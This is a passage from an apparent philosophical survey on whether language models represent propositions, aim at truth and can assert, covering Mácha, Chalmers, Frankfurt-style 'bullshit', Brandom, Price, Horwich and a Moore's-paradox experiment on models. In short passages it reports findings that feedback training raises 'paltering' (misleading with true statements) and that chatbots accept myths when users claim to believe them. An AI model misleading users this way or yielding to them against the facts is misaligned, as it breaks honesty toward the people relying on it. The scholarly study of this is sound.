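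Solving one problem would not solve the other. A model trained only on truths might still recombine the words into falsehoods, and a model that could represent propositions perfectly would still need some way to learn which ones are true. Mácha blames the representation problem for "confabulation", in which a model confidently states something that its training text never contained. The problem would also rule out truth as coherence, because coherence requires propositions that fit together, and Mácha argues that models only fit tokens together.

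Mácha's argument has this form:

1. Only propositions are true or false.
2. If a system does not represent propositions, truth cannot guide what it outputs.
3. Language models represent tokens and not propositions.
4. So truth cannot guide what language models output.

Whether language models represent propositions depends on the standard, and Mácha's is demanding. A proposition must be a discrete unit that the system can recombine with others, and it must have a truth value or a probability. An engineer must be able to find it and change it individually. It must also be linked to a checkable state of affairs, or to a good substitute such as a curated database.

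Current models probably fail this test. Mácha cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to correct its answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia, which suggests that the model doesn't store each fact in a separate place.

But Mácha also grants that models do represent propositions, spread across a vast number of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The complaint is then that models don't store propositions as discrete units, and it is hard to see why truth could guide only a system that does. If "represent" means storing propositions as discrete units, the third premise is plausible but the second is not. Counting spread-out storage as well makes the second premise plausible, but Mácha has then given up the third.

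Confabulation also has a competing explanation. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues predicts that base models will make up people's birthdays when the real ones appear only once in the training text, regardless of how the models store facts. Even a system with a perfect way to store Adam Kalai's date of birth would have to guess or admit that it did not know if it had no date to store.

### Reading beliefs off a model's internals

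Mácha's main opponent is the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks researchers can find propositions in models as they are. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case.

Chalmers argues that detecting which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are also active in "Don't kill humans". Detecting a proposition is not enough either, since a system that represents a war might be treating it as a fact or as a goal. The eventual aim is a "thought logger", a program that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. In a game of chess, it might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move would achieve it. Chalmers avoids the question of whether such systems have minds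 by using a thin notion of attitude, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70.

The proposal grew out of "radical interpretation", the project of working out from scratch what someone believes and means. Davidson wanted to do this from behaviour alone, while David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. Chalmers lets the interpreter use the computational facts about a network, nearly all of which researchers can record, along with relevant facts about its surroundings.

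One existing method, causal tracing, looks for the place where a model stores a fact:

1. Researchers give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its internal states as it produces "Paris".
2. They run it again but corrupt the states for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer produces "Paris".
3. They put the original states back, a few at a time, and note which ones restore the answer.

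The internal states that most affect a model's answer tend to lie in a middle layer, apart from those just before the output. Researchers have adjusted the weights there to make a model answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see it. That looks like a change in what the model takes to be true, not just in one string of words. But the change was fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", and it also handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

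Other researchers have decoded propositions from a model's internal states piece by piece. One classifier identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third matches names to countries. Together they can recover, for example, that a text says Greg lives in Italy. A list of active concepts could not distinguish this text from one in which Greg lives elsewhere and someone else lives in Italy. So models combine concepts in roughly the way propositions require. But a system can represent what a text says without accepting it as true.

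Mácha objects that the middle layers are the wrong place to look because post-training and editing create and distort them. But the middle layers are part of the network from the start, and causal tracing finds facts there before anyone edits the model. The distortion is real, but it shows that people edit models badly. The models could still have represented the facts before the edit.

A deeper objection rests on Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can interpret someone only if we judge most of their beliefs to be true and consistent. We recognize errors only against a background of agreement. Mácha argues that language models hallucinate so pervasively that no such background exists. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence is against it. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science and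 advanced mathematics. Anyone who asks a current chatbot a hundred ordinary questions will agree with most of the answers, so the principle of charity, if anything, supports interpreting language models.

Chalmers also suggests that the best possible predictor of text may need generally true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that "best" could mean most probable or most truthful, and that these differ. They do differ, but Chalmers needs only the weaker point that truth often helps with prediction, as it does when the text to be predicted is the answer to a sum.

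### Whether human error would prove the same about people

People also say many false things, and Chalmers doubts that this shows they lack beliefs. When a model consistently gives the same answer, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. When its answer changes with the wording of the question, Chalmers compares it to a person who is partway between believing something and not believing it.

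If false statements proved that a speaker lacked propositions, people would lack them too. Mácha rejects that conclusion and argues that human errors are of a different kind. A person who makes a mistake has reasoned badly within a system of beliefs that could have justified a better answer. A model produces true and false statements by the same statistical mechanism and has no separate part that justifies them.

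This reply assumes what it needs to prove. A person's true and false statements also come from one brain, and nobody has found a separate module for justification there. Mácha credits people with a propositional framework because they can give reasons, notice contradictions and take things back. Researchers can test a model for these abilities. If the model lacks them, that is evidence against it having beliefs, but errors alone are not.

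A similar problem arises if each fact must be stored in its own place, where an engineer could change it without affecting the rest. Human brains may well fail to meet that requirement too, and most people would rather drop it than conclude that nobody believes anything.

### Building propositions into a model

Mácha proposes to give models what they lack by encoding "atomic propositions" directly in their basic vectors. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where atomic propositions are independent, meaning that the truth of one never determines the truth of another. Ideally, each proposition would have its own direction in the model's vector space, at right angles to all the others. An engineer could then correct the model's output about the capital of Namibia without changing its output about Russia.

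A space can have no more directions at right angles to one another than it has dimensions. Chalmers uses a round figure of 10,000 dimensions for the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A space of that size would have room for 10,000 fully independent propositions, and the facts about one small town could fill it. A model can fit in many more directions if they are only nearly at right angles, but then a change along one slightly alters others, which is the interference that Mácha wants to remove.

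Mácha admits that the number of vectors would have to grow enormously and that it is unclear which propositions should count as atomic. Wittgenstein abandoned the idea that atomic propositions are independent because simple propositions about degrees exclude one another. For example, a rod that is exactly two metres long cannot also be exactly three. Mácha therefore treats independence as an ideal for engineers to approximate, and offers the plan as a research programme without claiming it is feasible. Even if it worked, someone would still have to supply the true propositions.

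Two kinds of finding would refute Mácha's position. The first is a state inside a model that encodes the same proposition across paraphrases and languages, that the model uses in reasoning, and that researchers can change without disturbing unrelated facts. The Eiffel Tower edit meets only some of these conditions. The second is a model that has no discrete propositions but almost never confabulates, which would show that truth can guide a system without them.

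### Bullshit and indifference

The best-known version of the claim about plausibility borrows the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells the residents of a town that they are what makes it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, though it may be. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that bullshitters need not deceive anyone about the facts or about their own beliefs, but they do try to hide what they are up to.

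In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They could not simply adopt Frankfurt's account, which requires an intention to deceive. As Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) put it in *Correction*, a note on their original article, they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all. They therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. Their central argument concerns the soft kind:

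1. A statement is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT produces statements because they are likely, and is indifferent to whether they are true.
3. So ChatGPT's statements are bullshit, including the true ones.

Mácha accepts that language models resemble human bullshitters but thinks the comparison fails. Human bullshitters know what truth is and could speak truthfully if they wished, so they are indifferent to a standard they understand. In Mácha's view, a language model has no concept of truth, so it cannot be indifferent to truth.

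Hicks and colleagues can answer that indifference is the absence of concern, so even a mindless thing can be indifferent. Fisher points out that the wind in the trees has no concern for truth, but when it makes a "shhh" sound it is not bullshitting, because it is not saying anything. If a chatbot has no mental states, it may not be saying anything either.

The argument therefore adds little to the dispute over whether models can judge truth. If a model has no notion of truth, calling it indifferent means only that truth plays no part in how it produces text, which the argument from training was already supposed to establish. If it does have one, researchers can measure how indifferent it is.

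*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth. It reports that training on human feedback goes together with greater indifference and, in particular, with more "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. This supports the worry that raters reward answers for sounding good. But it counts against the claim that models are indifferent by design, because a system already completely indifferent to truth could not become more so.

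On Fisher's own definition, which does not refer to attitudes, a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a statement it has not assessed for truth. Models can therefore bullshit but do not have to. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of how John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond in front of photographers. A month later it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. That is possible, but two replies to one prompt are weak evidence, since retraining could have changed the answer without adding a check. The definition also leaves open what it takes for a model to assess a statement, which was the original question.

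Bullshit can also be defined by what a statement says instead of the intent behind it, as in an account by the philosopher Cohen that *Chatbot apologies* (2025) mentions. A critic who used this definition would have to examine each output, and "Paris is in France" would surely not count as bullshit.

To refute the charge that language models are indifferent to truth, researchers would have to show that a model's answers depend on truth even when something else favors a false answer, such as a popular myth or a user who plainly wants one. In the myth experiment, all four chat models rejected most of the myths, which would be unexpected if they were completely indifferent to truth, but they generally accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them.

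## The claim that calling something true requires a commitment

Some philosophers think that anyone who calls a statement true or false takes a stand on it and so takes on obligations to other people, such as defending the claim if challenged or retracting it if it turns out to be wrong. Putting a statement forward as true in this way is called assertion. These philosophers would deny that a chatbot had called any popular myth false, even if it rejected every one of them whatever the user believed.

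### Grasping a thought and judging it true

In *The Thought* (1918), the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished between grasping a thought (roughly, understanding a proposition), judging that it is true, and making that judgement known by asserting it. Someone who asks "Is Paris in France?" grasps the same thought as someone who says "Paris is in France", but she has not judged it to be true. Likewise, a speaker can assert "If Paris is in Spain, this map is wrong" without judging that Paris is in Spain.

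Frege also argued that the word "true" does not turn a thought into a judgement. "It is true that Paris is in France" has the same content as "Paris is in France", and an actor can say either on stage without asserting anything. No special word would help, because the actor could say that word too. If Frege was right, a chatbot does not show that it has judged anything when it outputs "That is true". An internal state that represents a proposition does not show this either, since the state might correspond only to grasping a thought without judging it to be true.

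Michael Dummett used a similar point to criticize theories of truth. In *Truth* (1959), he compares truth with winning a game. A teacher could explain to a newcomer how chess pieces move and which final positions count as won, lost or drawn, but never mention that players try to win. The newcomer could then classify every position correctly without knowing what winning is, because he wouldn't know whether players try to checkmate their opponents or to get checkmated themselves.

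Tarski's clauses for the small language also omit speakers' aim of making true statements, which Dummett considers part of the concept of truth. A program that follows the clauses sorts the sentences into two groups, and it would sort them just as well if its programmer swapped the labels "true" and "false".

The comparison doesn't clearly exclude machines, though. Developers train chess programs to win, and most people would readily say that such a program plays to win. Training a language model on mathematics problems, with a program that checks its answers, similarly pushes it towards correct ones. A critic who thinks the model doesn't aim at truth has to explain what it lacks that the chess program has, or deny that the chess program aims at anything.

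### Truth and good evidence

Speakers seem to aim for more than good evidence when they assert something. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with an infection, relying on a laboratory test with an excellent record, but the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient is healthy. The doctor was not careless, but her diagnosis was wrong, and she should withdraw it as soon as she hears about the mix-up.

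In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright argued that deflationists have to accept truth and justification as different standards, because the T-schema treats "not" in a way that justification does not:

1. By the T-schema, "p" is true if and only if p. So "p" is not true if and only if not p.
2. The T-schema also covers the negation, so "not p" is true if and only if not p.
3. Therefore "p" is not true if and only if "not p" is true.

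The last line fails if "justified" replaces "true". Nobody has good grounds for saying that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but that doesn't give anyone good grounds for saying that it is not even. The two standards are hard to tell apart in practice, because a speaker trying to meet either one has to go by her evidence. Wright concluded that truth is a norm distinct from justification, and that deflationists are wrong to treat "true" as merely a convenient device.

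Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, accepts that there is a norm here but denies that it is really about truth. A speaker should assert that the bridge is open only if the bridge is open, assert that snow is white only if snow is white, and so on. None of these rules contains the word "true". People need the word only to state all the rules at once, just as the lawyer needed it to endorse a whole report. The rules are also easy to explain without a theory of truth, since a driver who acts on the belief that the bridge is open will get across only if it is open.

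Horwich's reply may well save deflationism, but the doctor still has to withdraw her diagnosis. A system that never took back a well-supported claim that turned out to be false would lack something that competent speakers have, whether the rule belongs to the concept of truth or to the practice of assertion.

### Speakers who don't mind disagreement

The pragmatist Richard Rorty doubted that the difference between truth and justification matters in practice. As Knowles (2026) explains, Rorty agreed that truth cannot be reduced to justification or usefulness, but denied that truth is a norm or goal of inquiry. For example, someone deciding whether to drive to a bridge can only consult her reasons for thinking that it is open. If a friend tells her to also consider whether it is *really* open, she has nothing more to do.

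In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, Price (2026) returns to an answer he first gave Rorty at a 1999 workshop, that a norm of truth makes a huge difference to behaviour. Price's *Truth as Convenient Friction* (2003) describes an imaginary community without that norm. Its members criticize one another for asserting things they don't believe or don't have adequate grounds for, but they never treat an assertion as incorrect just because it is false.

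Suppose two engineers in this community, Anna and Ben, disagree about whether an old bridge will survive the winter. Both are sincere and have reasons for their views. Each notes the other's opinion and goes home, as people elsewhere might if one preferred tea and the other coffee. In an ordinary community, truth is what Price calls "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another." Anna and Ben would feel that one of them must be wrong, which would give them a motive to compare their evidence.

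A defender of Rorty could say that Anna will keep checking anyway if she has to cross the bridge. But if she checks because her well-supported opinion might be mistaken, she is already using the standard that Price's speakers lack.

These speakers could even have the word "true". Ben could say "That's true" whenever he shared someone's opinion, and he could accept every instance of the T-schema. A derivation in Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* helps to show why this would not be enough. If the bridge survives, Ben believes something that is not true, and if it collapses, Anna does. So one of them believes something that is not true, which follows from the T-schema and ordinary logic alone. To conclude that one of them has made a mistake, they also need the principle that it is a mistake to believe what is not true. Price's speakers could accept the rest of the argument without concluding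 that anyone was mistaken.

Many people would say that two people can disagree about whether rhubarb is delicious without either being at fault. A later paper by Wright defends this idea by allowing truth to consist in different things for different subjects. So having the norm of truth can't mean treating every disagreement as a sign of error. The test is whether a speaker treats disagreements about bridges differently from those about rhubarb.

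A base model seems to have even less at stake than Anna and Ben, because it will continue Anna's report in favour of the bridge and Ben's report against it. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot is like them. If a user asks, it will probably answer that Anna and Ben cannot both be right, but its training text contains many similar remarks. How it behaves when someone disagrees with it would be better evidence.

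For example, researchers could ask a chatbot to assess a bridge, then show it a careful report that reaches the opposite conclusion. One of Price's speakers, who lacks the norm of truth, would call both views reasonable and stop there. A speaker with the norm would look for where the two arguments diverge and work out which is mistaken, even if nobody had asked her to reconcile them. She would not do this for a disagreement about whether rhubarb tastes good. She would also withdraw a carefully reasoned diagnosis after learning that the laboratory had mixed up the samples, and recheck any advice she had based on it.

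In the myth experiment, chatbots tended to give way to users who offered no new evidence. This would not count as the required commitment, since it doesn't look like respect for truth. But it doesn't fit Price's speakers either, because they would keep their own opinions.

### What a speaker takes on

Robert Brandom has the most developed account of assertion as commitment. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes assertion as a move in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". If Anna asserts that the bridge is closed, she permits others to rely on her word and repeat what she said. She also takes on responsibility for justifying her statement if someone challenges it, and she commits herself to its consequences, for example that the bus will have to take another route. Her listeners keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say.

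A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things does none of this, however reliable it is, because it does not treat "That's red" as a reason for or against anything else. On Brandom's account, a person who calls someone else's statement true takes on the same commitment as the speaker. The chatbot's "Yes" would therefore count as calling "Paris is in France" true only if it made the chatbot answerable for that statement.

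Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, uses Brandom's approach to argue that debates about reference miss part of the problem. Even if "Paris" in a model's output refers to the city, the model may still make statements about it that are false or that change from one occasion to the next. Poibeau therefore focuses on whether anyone is accountable for the statements rather than on what the words refer to.

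Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that holding the company that runs a chatbot responsible for what it says leaves a gap, because the commitments in speech hold between the speakers themselves. If Anna tells Ben that the bridge is closed, Ben is entitled to ask *her* why. A company may owe compensation for bad advice, but it has usually never seen the sentence that misled the user and has no reasons of its own for it. Löhr thinks we must either conclude that chatbots do not speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them.

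### Whether anyone can hold a chatbot to its word

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions that a system must meet to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first condition because the function of its outputs is at most to be probable. Post-training for correct answers may give a chatbot's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the chatbot still fails the second condition.

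Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by sanctions. A speaker can be sanctioned only if other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and training on human feedback arguably makes some models sensitive to people's judgements of them. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. That would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

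The argument for the last requirement, that a speaker must have interests, uses the example of a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility, and it responds, but it does not assert that the room is at 20 degrees. The example is partly convincing, but the thermometer also cannot defend a reading or draw any conclusion from it. That may be why it does not assert anything, in which case the example does not show that a speaker needs interests.

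Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from a premise about respect. A speaker has "discursive respect" for a conversational partner if she is disposed to give proper weight to the partner's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. If a stranger wants to find platform 4, for example, she tries to direct him correctly. Almotahari argues that assertion, in the sense that matters, requires the ability to pass on knowledge as successful human assertions do. This requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker, which in turn requires discursive respect. Almotahari concludes that current language models cannot assert because they cannot have discursive respect.

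Almotahari argues that chatbots can't have discursive respect because respect in a joint activity demands respect in return. If a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same, but we don't. A person who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, whereas a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing.

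Closing the browser tab may be harmless because the only goal in the conversation was the user's, and she has what she wanted, so the example is weaker evidence than it looks. Almotahari also suggests that we owe discursive respect only to creatures that can be harmed by disrespect, for instance by being made to feel small. But a system could presumably give proper weight to a user's goal without being vulnerable to that harm. Almotahari would answer that this disposition differs from respect in an important way, because it puts nobody under an obligation. The argument then depends on whether assertion requires a speaker with moral standing, or only one that reliably tries to get things right for the listener.

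Almotahari allows that language models may have beliefs and knowledge of the world, but doubts that they understand how the truth of a sentence should govern its use. Bullshitters do understand this, which is partly why people blame them.

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* takes a more generous view by distinguishing norm-sensitive systems, which adjust their behaviour when they break a norm, from norm-responsible agents, which also recognize the norm as binding on themselves. In Leighton's example, a user tells a chatbot that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the chatbot apologizes and corrects itself. It has learned to follow the norm of admitting errors, so it takes part in the practice of language. But it may name Sydney again in a new conversation, and Leighton concludes that it never really revised its view.

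That conclusion does not follow from the repeated mistake alone. A person who could not form new memories might also name Sydney again the next day, even though she had sincerely taken it back. A chatbot that kept a record of corrections could pass this test, but Leighton does not think memory would be enough. The system would also have to treat its earlier statements as its own commitments. It is hard to say what evidence would show this if a record of corrections, consistent answers and a readiness to give reasons would not. Leighton calls what is missing self-awareness, so the dispute about assertion becomes partly about whether models are aware of themselves.

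Williams and Bayne think that some speech falls between full assertion and no assertion at all. Suppose a father asks his toddler what she did today and she answers "Zoo!" She seems to be doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she may not understand much of what she says, have much idea of what her father believes, or care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call this "proto-assertion" and think that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. A chatbot understands the norms of assertion far better than a toddler does, and it can defend and explain a statement or withdraw one that turns out to be unsupported.

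Williams and Bayne prefer this to two other compromises. One is that a chatbot speaks on behalf of someone else, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. But nobody decides in advance what a general-purpose chatbot should say, so usually nobody is in the father's position. The other, from Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), is that people who talk to a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like pocket calculators, except that they are better props.

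It's hard to believe that every child starts to assert at a precise moment. Some philosophers insist that, as with promising, one either asserts or doesn't, and that may be true of a particular statement by a competent adult. The idea of proto-assertion is also useful in practice because it lets researchers test the abilities involved in assertion one at a time, such as knowing what an assertion implies about the speaker.

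### Moore's paradox as a test

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves of the sentence can be true at once. It is absurd because a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. If she were only reading the words "It is raining" from a card, she could add "but I don't believe that" without absurdity.

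Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this to test whether language models take the act of assertion into account. They tested 12 models: eleven open-weight ones from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each model both with and without written reasoning before its answer. The models read about a speaker called Robin, who "sincerely" made a statement, and had to answer whether what she said made sense. Each of 200 everyday statements appeared in three versions:

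- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" (coherent).
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (Moorean).
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't" (contradictory).

Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, which is also how people rank them. Reasoning made every family accept the Moorean sentences less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku rejected them when reasoning, while the K2 and Gemma models still accepted them about half the time.

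The models might have memorized that sentences ending "but I don't believe that" are odd. To check, the researchers reworded the second half or inserted another remark in the middle, such as that the back gate is closed too. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, though a few individual models did for some wordings.

The researchers then kept the words the same and changed what Robin was doing. In the new story, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Two control sentences checked whether the classroom setting made models more lenient about everything. The figures show how far acceptance rose or fell, in percentage points, when the story moved to the classroom:

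| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with its first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out, which is close to the distinction Frege drew with the actor. A system that judged only how odd the words sound would have no basis for treating the worksheet sentence so differently from "It's my turn, but I don't believe that".

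Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know how the models reached these judgements. A listener could work out that the Moorean sentence is odd by asking when a speaker would say it. The researchers therefore described 12 situations that Robin might be in, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They tested each model in two roles:

- As a speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was, in each situation, to say "p", "not p", "I don't know whether p" or the Moorean sentence.
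- As a listener, it read what Robin had said and rated how likely she was to be in each situation.

If a model understood listeners by imagining speakers, the two sets of ratings should match. A listener who hears the Moorean sentence should consider only the situations in which the imagined speaker would say it.

The models' responses as speakers often did not match their responses as listeners. In one kind of case, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks dangerous and she can't bring herself to believe that it is safe. As speakers, most models expected her to say that it was not safe. In general, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models acted as if people should assert what they believe, even against their evidence, and most of them ruled out the Moorean sentence here. But as listeners, many of the same models took the Moorean sentence to come from someone in Robin's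 position.

Without reasoning, the listeners considered 2 to 34 per cent of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out, depending on the family. With reasoning, they considered 27 to 58 per cent. Only three models matched in every situation without reasoning, and one did with it.

The method may exaggerate the mismatch. The researchers used a cutoff to turn each rating into "possible" or "not possible", and for the speakers it was between 4 and 15 per cent. Suppose a model, as speaker, gives the Moorean sentence a 3 per cent chance in the skywalk case, a 9 per cent chance when Robin is reading aloud, and no chance otherwise. If the situations are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears the sentence should give the skywalk case a probability of 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent. With a cutoff of 5 per cent, the skywalk case would count as "not possible" for the speaker but "possible"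 for the listener, so the ratings would be counted as a mismatch even though they are consistent.

The models' written reasoning is separate evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The researchers collected 1,741 passages of reasoning about Moorean sentences. When Robin's statement had no special context, 70 per cent of the passages cited a rule, such as the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and went straight to "No". Nearly half of all the passages mentioned Moore's paradox by name. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku always cited the rule and rejected the sentence on that basis about half the time, although the researchers thought the context made the sentence acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Larger commercial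 models may also behave differently.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The classroom result makes this seem too strong. A model that applies "sincere assertion implies belief" when Robin asserts something, but not when she reads aloud, has learned something about what speakers do. It may have learned the rule from philosophy texts, whereas people usually notice the absurdity without having heard of Moore. Even so, the models did learn the rule, and they applied it to unfamiliar sentences and settings.

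In all these tests, though, the model judged Robin. A model could correctly identify what Robin's assertions commit her to without committing itself to anything, just as someone can know the rules of chess without playing it. A more direct test would look for Moorean behaviour in the model's own answers, for instance by checking whether it answers a user that the gate is closed and then, when asked separately, gives that statement a low probability. Allen and colleagues found something similar when older models both verified and refuted the same answers.

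## The claim that mastering the word "true" is enough

Deflationists hold that the T-schema, or something like it, is all there is to say about truth. If they are right, a system that uses the word "true" as the schema requires should have the concept, whether or not it can commit itself to anything. Critics reply that following the schema takes more than it seems to.

### From Frege's violets to Horwich's minimalism

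According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett traced deflationism to Frege's remark that "It is true that" adds nothing to the content of a sentence. Frege's example was "I smell the scent of violets". But the remark only applies to sentences that state the thought being called true. If someone says "My conjecture is true", deleting "is true" leaves "My conjecture", which isn't a sentence.

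In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that someone who says "It is true that Caesar was murdered" is only saying that Caesar was murdered. "He is always right" is harder to rephrase this way, so Ramsey rewrote it as "For all p, if he asserts p, then p". He concluded that the word "true" is needed grammatically in English here but adds no content. Ramsey applied "true" to propositions, though he didn't think they were abstract objects.

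W. V. O. Quine distrusted propositions and applied "true" to sentences. Putting quotation marks around "Snow is white" changes the subject from snow to words, and adding "is true" changes it back, so he called the truth predicate "a device of disquotation". Disquotation works only for what Quine called eternal sentences, which have the same truth value no matter who utters them or when. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I live in Oslo". If the chatbot called this sentence true and then removed the quotation marks, it would be claiming that it lives in Oslo.

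Paul Horwich returned to propositions in *Truth* (1998). The user said that she lives in Oslo, which is true if and only if she does, so the chatbot can restate it as "You live in Oslo". Horwich calls his view minimalism. Unlike Frege and Ramsey, he thinks that "is true" attributes a property to a proposition, though not one with a hidden nature for philosophers or scientists to discover. He supports this with an inference:

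1. Oscar's claim is true.
2. Oscar's claim is the proposition that snow is white.
3. So the proposition that snow is white is true.
4. So snow is white.

The third line comes from substituting one name for another, which makes sense only if the first line is a statement about Oscar's claim. A follower of Ramsey could rewrite the first line as "For some p, Oscar claims that p, and p". But that requires a new kind of variable that stands in for whole sentences, and Horwich thinks we have the word "true" so that we don't need one.

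### What Horwich's criterion requires

Horwich doesn't define "true" by giving a synonym. He describes what it takes to understand the word, using this version of the schema:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

For a normal English speaker, Horwich says, understanding "true" consists in two facts:

- (a) She is disposed to accept instances of the schema, such as "The proposition that Paris is beautiful is true if and only if Paris is beautiful".
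- (b) This disposition explains why she accepts the other sentences containing "true" that she does.

The concept of truth is then what the word "true" contributes to the beliefs that such a speaker uses it to express. Having the concept means being disposed to accept instances of the schema, and having the rest of one's use of "true" stem from that disposition. Horwich compares this to the idea that our conception of number comes from a disposition to accept the axioms of arithmetic, although there are infinitely many of them.

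Wyatt reports in *Is TRUTH primitive?* that Horwich later limited the criterion to instances that the person understands. Horwich also had to exclude some instances, because the instance for the liar sentence leads to a contradiction. He wanted to exclude as few as possible but didn't work out exactly which ones. A system that mechanically accepted every instance would therefore accept too many.

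### A checklist for a language model

Horwich wasn't writing about machines, but neither (a) nor (b) mentions brains or bodies. For a language model, they suggest five tests:

1. The model moves from "The ferry leaves at noon" to "It is true that the ferry leaves at noon" and back. It also moves from "It is not true that the ferry leaves at noon" to "The ferry does not leave at noon".
2. It does the same with sentences that probably never appeared in its training text, such as "The heron on the third lock gate has a blue ring on its left leg".
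3. It can handle blind endorsement, where a speaker calls something true without repeating it. An example is the test described earlier, in which a model that accepts "Everything in the report is true" has to conclude that the bridge is closed if the report says so.
4. It can handle "true" after "if". From "If what Oscar said is true, the lock is closed" and "Oscar said that the river is in flood", it concludes that the lock is closed if the river is in flood. It doesn't conclude that the river is in flood.
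5. It distinguishes "true" from similar predicates. From "Everything in the report is widely believed", it doesn't conclude that the bridge is closed.

A system that used "That's true" only to signal agreement would fail the fourth test, because someone who says "If that's true" hasn't agreed to anything.

A critic could still say that a model passed because it had learned each pattern separately, in which case it would fail condition (b). Researchers could check this by inventing a word, telling the model only that the proposition that p is "plim" if and only if p, and repeating the last three tests with "plim" in place of "true". Horwich's later version of the criterion similarly considers what a person would accept if she supposed that some predicate obeyed the schema. Passing with "plim" would show that the model can work out the other uses from the schema. It wouldn't prove that the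 model does so with "true", but it would make it much less likely that the model had learned each pattern separately.

Horwich's theory has trouble with some generalizations, such as "Every proposition of the form 'if p, then p' is true". The schema lets a person prove that any particular proposition of this form is true. But a proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many instances of the schema, and those don't cover every proposition. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich's Minimalism about Truth* (2023) argues that a single example is enough if the reasoner treats it as arbitrary, much as a geometer proves something about all triangles from one drawing. If that is right, a model should be able to reason this way too, and researchers could ask it to explain why the choice of example doesn't matter.

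The argument for crediting a model with the concept is then:

1. To have the concept of truth is to understand the word "true" or an equivalent.
2. To understand the word is to be disposed to accept the instances of the schema that one understands, where this disposition explains one's other uses of the word.
3. A model that passes the tests has this disposition, and the disposition explains its other uses.
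4. So a model that passes the tests has the concept of truth.

Whether current models do pass is a question for experiments. Even if they do, each of the first three steps is open to dispute.

### Whether accepting a sentence requires belief

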